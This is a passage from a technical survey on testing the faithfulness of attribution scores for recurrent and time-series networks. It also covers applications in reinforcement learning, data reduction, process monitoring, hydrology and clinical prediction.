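Even with the same replacement and the same network, two reasonable measures can rank the methods differently, as the linear example from the first section shows. Its output of 0.5 is the sum of four contributions: 1 from u(1), 0.5 from u(2), 1 from v(2) and −2 from v(3). One method ranks these entries by absolute contribution, another by signed contribution, and a third by using a mask that preserves the output with as few entries as possible. The mask selects u(2) and ties the other three, so the earliest of them, u(1), comes next.

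| Ranking | Top two entries | Net change after removing both | Sum of the two changes | Error if only the top entry is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute contribution | v(3), u(1) | 1 | **3** | 2.5 |
| Signed contribution | u(1), v(2) | **2** | 2 | 0.5 |
| Preserving mask | u(2), u(1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0** |

Each ranking is the best on one measure. Removing v(3) raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5, and then removing u(1) lowers it to 1.5, so the net change is only 1 although the output moved by 3 in total. Removing v(2) as well returns the output to 0.5, so the net change is zero even though all three entries affect the output.

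The cumulative measure in *TIMING*, called cumulative prediction difference (CPD), avoids this cancellation. Its formula is

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here x_k is the sequence after removing the k entries with the highest absolute scores, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes. With two classes, a change of 0.1 in the predicted risk therefore adds 0.2 to the CPD. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scored entries first, so lower values are better. With the learned masks, removing these supposedly unimportant entries changed the output considerably, because the masks tend to give a score of zero to entries that lower the prediction.

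The order of removal can inflate CPD. Suppose four entries add 3, 3, −3 and −3 to a network's log-odds, and the predicted probability is 0.5. Removing both positive entries first takes the probability to 0.05 and then almost to zero, where it can hardly fall further. The probability moves by a total of 1.0 over the four removals. If positive and negative entries alternate, it moves between 0.5 and 0.05 each time, for a total of 1.8. Both orders remove the same four entries, whose absolute scores are equal. The paper therefore warns against using the signs to arrange the order.

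CPD can also rank methods differently from tests with planted signals. On the synthetic "Switch-Feature" data, ExtrMask located the planted signal with a precision of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for integrated gradients, but its CPD was lower (0.174 compared with 0.196). Nobody knows how much of the signal the network used, so we can't tell from these results which method explained the network better.

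### Retraining and randomised weights

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They removed the top-scored inputs from both the training and the test data, trained a new network, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on data with these gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

However, as in the tests of TIME and DeepACTIF, the map describes the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose two sensors, A and B, always give the same reading, and the original network uses only A. A correct map gives all the credit to A. When A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B and is just as accurate, so A wrongly appears not to have mattered. Turbé and colleagues conclude that retraining reveals properties of the dataset, such as redundancy, rather than what the original network used.

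The position of the gaps can also reveal the class. If a method always removes step 5 from one class and step 20 from the other, a new network can tell the classes apart by where the gap is, so its accuracy would stay high even though the evidence is gone.

Retraining is still in use. *AnchorMoE* (2026) keeps the top 20% of time steps, masks the rest, and reports the accuracy of a separate classifier retrained on what remains. This tests whether a method finds useful data, which can be valuable in itself, for example when choosing which measurements to collect.

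A more basic test is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and recompute the scores. If the scores stay the same, they cannot describe what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some attribution maps for image classifiers hardly depended on the model they were meant to explain, although the maps looked convincing to experts.

In recurrent networks, a sound method can look suspicious when its map for the trained network is compared with its map for the same network with random weights. An LSTM with random weights may forget early inputs just as a trained one does, so both maps would correctly emphasise the last steps. Gradient times input also keeps the shape of the input data, because a spike of 50 among values near 1 tends to dominate the map whatever the weights are. Passing the test proves little, because a map with the correct scores in reverse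 order would change just as much when the weights are randomised.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Scores for text can be tested without deleting anything. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained networks to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts by topic. They shuffled the sentences of the test texts and joined ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid document to "electronics", the word with the highest score should come from an electronics post.

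Their other test used networks that read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the subject, "link", should get the highest score, not "editor", which is closer to the verb. This checks whether a method can trace a dependency across several words.

Poerner and colleagues preferred these tests to human judgments, because people may not notice what a network has learned. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so it is a useful clue to a post's topic. Relevance propagation highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it.

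The table shows how often, for LSTMs, the top-scored word was the correct one. For verb agreement, it includes only sentences where the network predicted the right verb form.

| Method | Reviews | Newsgroups | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion of single words | 74% | 60% | 86% |
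| LRP, signal takes all | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT, gates held fixed | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |
| Word just before the verb | – | – | 66% |

With only two classes of reviews, the baseline of choosing a random word is correct 70% of the time, so the newsgroups separate the methods much better. For verb agreement, the baseline of always choosing the last word scores 66%, which is higher than the score for gradient size and nearly equal to that for LIMSSE. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on random snippets of up to six words and fits a linear function to the outputs, so it cannot detect a dependency longer than a snippet.

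Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did well on all three tasks, and both treated the gates as fixed weights. This agrees with the results on arithmetic and sentiment, where passing relevance only to the signal also worked best. Integrated gradients may have been at a disadvantage because Poerner and colleagues used only 50 steps along the path and suspected that the LSTM needed more.

The assumptions behind these tests do not always hold. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a good clue to the plural although it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute percentages. The tests also check only the highest-scoring word, so a map could be wrong about every other word and still pass.

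### Recent comparisons

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five forecasting models, using hourly data on electricity use and road traffic. They masked the top 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of entries and averaged the change in the forecast, which should be large. Then they masked everything except those entries, in which case the change should be small. These are their results for SegRNN, the recurrent model:

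| Method | Electricity, top masked | Electricity, rest masked | Traffic, top masked | Traffic, rest masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Ablation of single entries | 11.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.8 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 |
| TSR | 7.7 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| WinIT | 9.9 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| ExtrMask | 4.8 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| ContraLSP | 4.6 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 23.0 |
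| Dynamask | 3.9 | 16.9 | 4.1 | 23.9 |

WinTSR had the best average rank, and plain ablation came second. Both score an entry by how much the output changes when the entry is replaced, so the test suits them. The learned masks did worst, although ExtrMask and ContraLSP had led on MIMIC-III when *TIMING* removed 20% of the entries at once. Masking the top entries and masking the rest can also give opposite results. For a transformer on the electricity data, integrated gradients were the best of the eleven methods when the top entries were masked and the worst when the rest were masked.

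WinTSR also ranked first on MIMIC-III, but the figures behind that ranking are hard to interpret. Islam and Fox describe them as drops in the area under the curve, yet they report a drop of 0.90 for one network whose area started at only 0.77.

Researchers continue to build tests with known signals, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) offers a software package for generating them. A method with a good average result can still fail on many individual sequences, so *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting the distribution of test results over all samples.

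*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attribution scores on 30 series. On average, masking entries in order of their scores worsened the forecasts significantly faster than masking them at random. But the standard deviation of this advantage between series was about as large as its average. If the advantages followed a normal distribution, the scores would do worse than a random order in about 16% of series, or roughly five of the 30, even though the average advantage would be more than five standard errors above zero.

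## What can be concluded from the scores, and what are they used for?

A positive contribution means that an entry's value raised the output relative to the baseline, but a higher value would not necessarily raise it further. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is two standard deviations below average, and the network's risk score falls by 0.5 for each standard deviation that blood pressure rises. The contribution is −2 × −0.5 = +1, so the low reading raised the predicted risk, but the sensitivity is −0.5, so a higher reading would have lowered it. Readers therefore need to know whether a map shows contributions or sensitivities. They also need to know which output it explains, because in a model with two classes, evidence for one class is evidence against the other.

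### Adding up scores

Suppose a patient's temperature has a score of +2 at hour 3 and −2 at hour 9. The signed scores add up to 0, which is how far the temperature's whole history moved the output from the baseline. The absolute scores add up to 4, which measures how strongly the network responded to the temperature at each hour, even though the responses cancelled.

Absolute totals also grow with noise. If a variable has 100 scores that are each randomly 0.1 or -0.1, its absolute total is 10, while its signed total is typically about 1 in size. A frequently measured variable can therefore rank first even if it has little effect on the output.

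Attribution scores describe how a network uses its inputs, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, trained LSTMs to predict river discharge from precipitation, temperature and day length. Day length contributed positively in floods that they link to melting snow. They explain this by the seasons, since day length peaks in June. The score can be right about the network, which uses day length partly to tell the time of year, but it does not show that long days cause floods.

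### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Many users infer from a contribution how the output would change if the input changed. Four models with a single input x show why this inference fails. Each model outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0, and the current input is x = 2. Because x is the only input, completeness requires its contribution to equal the output.

| Model | Contribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
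|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then constant at 2 | 2 | none |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 2 | output falls |
| x up to x = 1, then 2 − x | 0 | output falls |

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. For any score and any behaviour of the model near the current input, there is a model with both. Someone who sees only the score therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls as the input increases.

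The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Networks with ReLU units meet the second condition. An LSTM's functions are smooth, but the curves in the table would be just as misleading with rounded corners.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a better decision. The other is checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A guarantee that fails for some models might still hold for most networks in practice, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. None of the experiments used recurrent networks. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of the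 datasets. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the score and the baseline together determine the coefficient, or to gradients, which correctly describe very small changes. It also doesn't cover learned masks and other methods without completeness, although Bilodeau and colleagues note that no theory shows when masking methods are reliable.

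They recommend testing the model directly. For example, one can raise the heart rate reading at hour 20 and run the network again to see whether the predicted risk rises. This takes a lot of computation when many inputs may change together. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

The result is a strong reason not to use contributions to answer "what if" questions, but a much weaker objection to using them for their intended purpose, which is to explain how the output came to differ from the baseline output.

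### Replies to the theorem

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to gradients. The paper defines an informative explanation as one that reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could be the model. If the model can be any differentiable function, a gradient at one point is not informative, because the function may bend immediately beyond that point. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small slopes and curvature, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer who owes people an explanation would also have to provide this kind of extra information.

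Other papers change the requirements for an attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive, and builds attributions for complex models from those for very simple ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single inputs can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. For time series, this is another reason to score segments or whole variables.

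*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two inputs are nearly identical, equally accurate networks can rely on different ones. A ranking of the inputs must then either change when the network is retrained or be wrong for some of the networks. Averaging the scores over many networks makes them more stable, but the two inputs get about equal scores, so neither ranks above the other. The average also describes the group of networks instead of any single one.

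### Moving rewards to the steps that earned them

Some uses do not require the scores to be faithful to the network, because the benefit can be measured directly. One is in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. If the reward comes only at the end of a game, it is hard to determine which of the agent's many actions earned it.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict a game's total reward, called the return, from the sequence of states and actions. The LSTM updates its prediction after every step, and the change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the predictions are 20, 20, 70, 70 and 90, the five steps receive 20, 0, 50, 0 and 20. If the actual return is 100, RUDDER adds the missing 10 at the end.

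Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best strategy remains the same however badly the LSTM divides the reward, because the total stays at 100. The scores therefore only need to be useful for learning. A good division speeds up learning, and a poor one slows it down.

They chose contributions over sensitivities because they needed to know what each action added to the return. They also considered integrated gradients and relevance propagation, but these use information from later in the sequence, which can make the rewards noisier. Later states may also contain a record of earlier successes. If the last screen shows a treasure the agent picked up at the start, the LSTM could predict the return from that screen alone, and picking up the treasure would receive no reward. They therefore give the LSTM the differences between successive states.

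In one of three artificial tasks, the agent has to defuse a bomb, although running away brings small immediate rewards. RUDDER learned all three tasks significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and the difference grew as the reward delay got longer.

The results on 52 Atari games are less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard training algorithm. The combination learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. They report considerably higher scores in four games selected for their long-delayed rewards, where the method should help. When rewards are not delayed, the time spent training the LSTM may not be worthwhile.

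### Reducing the data

In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) use attribution to shrink datasets before training compute-intensive models. They train Hydra, a fast classifier based on random convolutions, and compute attribution maps for a sample of its predictions. They then keep only the most important variables, or the most important time steps if the series has a single variable.

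To score a variable, they first average its signed scores over time within each sequence, so a variable that scores +2 and then −2 gets zero. This makes sense for deciding whether to delete the whole variable, because deleting it would remove both effects. They then combine the sequences in two ways:

- **Average first, then take the absolute value.** This gives a low score to variables that raise the output in some sequences and lower it in others.
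- **Take absolute values first, then average.** This gives a high score to any variable with large effects, whatever their signs.

They cut off each ranking where the scores level off and keep only the variables that pass both cuts. The first ranking works only if each score refers to the class that the model predicted for that sequence. If all scores referred to class 1, a variable that raised the output in every class 1 sequence and lowered it equally in every class 0 sequence would have an average score of zero, even though it separated the classes perfectly.

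On real datasets, the method removed 80% to 90% of the data, and classifiers retrained on the rest were about as accurate as those trained on everything. On synthetic series with one variable, it found over 90% of the relevant time steps, while other selection methods found at most 33%. The method also allowed ConvTran, a transformer, to train on datasets that had previously exceeded the available memory. The scores don't have to describe Hydra correctly for this use, because the accuracy of the retrained models shows whether the selection worked.

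Faithfulness does matter if a low average score is meant to show that an existing network ignores a variable. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model with two inputs and data points that all lie on a ring. The marginal Shapley value of one input is zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. The model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, here points off the ring, hide this dependence, as they did in the models that hid their reliance on race.

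Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. They prove that a small average absolute score then justifies dropping the input, even when KernelSHAP only approximates the Shapley values. But if each entry of a time series is its own column, shuffling destroys all correlation over time, so an entry may keep a high score only because of sequences that never occur.

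People can also use scores as leads. In the fraud case, the score for age prompted an audit, and in anomaly diagnosis, an operator inspects the suspected sensor. A wrong lead wastes time, but the audit or inspection can reveal the mistake.

### Explaining business processes

Companies use recurrent networks to predict how an ongoing case, such as a loan application, will end. In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) explain an LSTM's predictions by dividing each case into segments and computing a Shapley value for each segment. They argue that single events are too small a unit, because the effect of an activity often depends on what surrounds it.

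They place the boundaries at unusual transitions between activities. From past cases, they estimate the probability T that one activity directly follows another, and assign each transition the value −log T. An algorithm then finds the division with the lowest total, where each boundary removes the value of the transition it cuts but adds a fixed penalty. If three successive transitions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.8, their values are 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, so with a penalty of 1, the algorithm cuts only at the second. Because the values are added together, the method amounts to cutting at every transition whose probability is below some threshold.

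Sahatova and colleagues check the segment boundaries on simulated loan applications, where the turning points are known, and apply the method to real records from a lender and a Dutch municipality. The simulation tests the segmentation, but not whether the LSTM relied on the high-scoring segments. The rarity of a transition is not a reliable guide to its effect on the prediction. An analyst who wants to know why the network predicts a cancellation needs scores that are faithful to the network. Deciding how to prevent the cancellation also requires evidence about causes in the process itself.

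### How long rivers remember snow and rain

Hydrologists use scores to learn about rivers, which is a more demanding use. The scores must be faithful to the network, and the network must have learned how the river works.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained one LSTM for each of two US river basins to predict a day's discharge from 365 days of weather data. To estimate how far back the weather mattered, they computed integrated gradients, added up the signed scores of all variables for each day, and found the first day on which this sum changed by more than 0.002 from the day before. The number of days from that day to the prediction is the "time steps of influence".

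In the snowy basin, this number was below 10 to 20 days in summer. It rose during the winter and reached 140 to 150 days in spring, about the time since the snow season started. In the basin without snow, it rose to about 120 days in the wet season and fell to 10 to 15 days in the dry summer.

Hydrologists would expect this, since winter snow reaches the river only when it melts. But the measure depends on a threshold that Kratzert and colleagues chose by trial and error, and the signed scores for rain and warmth on the same day can cancel each other out.

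Kratzert and colleagues also examined the LSTM's memory cells. The dataset had no measurements of stored snow, so they compared the cells with the snow simulated by an established hydrological model. One cell followed the simulated snow closely. According to integrated gradients, precipitation increased its value, solar radiation decreased it, and the weather affected it only at temperatures around or below freezing. Unexpectedly, the cells followed groundwater more closely in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the river, and the researchers could not explain why.

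These checks compare the explanation with hydrology, not with the network's behavior. One could test the explanation directly by replacing all weather inputs older than 150 days with typical values and measuring how much the spring predictions change.

Jiang and colleagues applied integrated gradients on a much larger scale, using ten LSTMs for each of 1,077 European catchments. They kept the 977 catchments with good enough predictions and explained the highest discharge of each year, which gave 53,968 peaks. They averaged the ten networks' scores to reduce the effect of random differences in training. For each flood, they then added up each variable's signed scores over the last 7 days and over the 173 days before that, and grouped floods for which these six sums were similar.

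The floods fell into three groups. Recent precipitation was most important in 49.9% of them, and earlier precipitation, which leaves the soil wet, in 34.6%. Recent temperature was most important in the remaining 15.5%, which points to melting snow. Over 70 years, floods from snowmelt became less common and floods from recent precipitation more common.

The evidence for this interpretation is better than for the two American basins. The snowmelt floods occurred mainly in northern Europe and the mountains, although the networks received no information about location beyond what weather and day length reveal. Four earlier studies that used other methods also found snowmelt important in northern Europe and the Alps. Two of them attributed floods from northern France to northern Germany almost entirely to wet soil, whereas Jiang and colleagues also found a large role for heavy rain. A recent period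 of 5 days led to the same conclusions, so the results did not depend much on the exact window. This evidence supports the broad pattern across Europe more than the explanation of any single flood.

### From scores to clinical concepts

A doctor may struggle to use a map with thousands of separate scores. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* describes a method that groups the scores into concepts, each with a short list of variables and up to four time windows. A concept might combine several signs of kidney failure during the second day.

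The method works in two stages, and the original model stays unchanged:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's internal representations from a dictionary of 1,280 concepts, using only a few at a time. All patients share the same dictionary.
2. A second network selects the concepts that matter for each patient's prediction. Its training rewards a selection that reproduces the prediction by itself and changes the prediction when removed.

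A language model then describes each concept based on the patients in whom that concept is most active. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) applies a similar method to LSTMs in hydrology. Its concepts include snowmelt and flash floods, and each concept's effect on the predicted discharge depends on the river basin.

The clinical method was tested on 48-hour records from two intensive-care databases, with five models that predict outcomes such as death or readmission. Most of the models were transformers, and one combined a transformer with Mamba layers. Four clinicians found the concepts plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40. These ratings test whether the concepts are useful to the reader, but the concepts must also be faithful to the model if doctors are to rely on them to judge a prediction.

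To test this, the researchers replaced the readings each method scored as most important with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, and measured how much the prediction changed. Replacing the readings chosen by the new method caused the largest change in four of the five models. However, the new method had an advantage in this test over methods such as integrated gradients, because its second stage was trained to find concepts whose removal changes the prediction.
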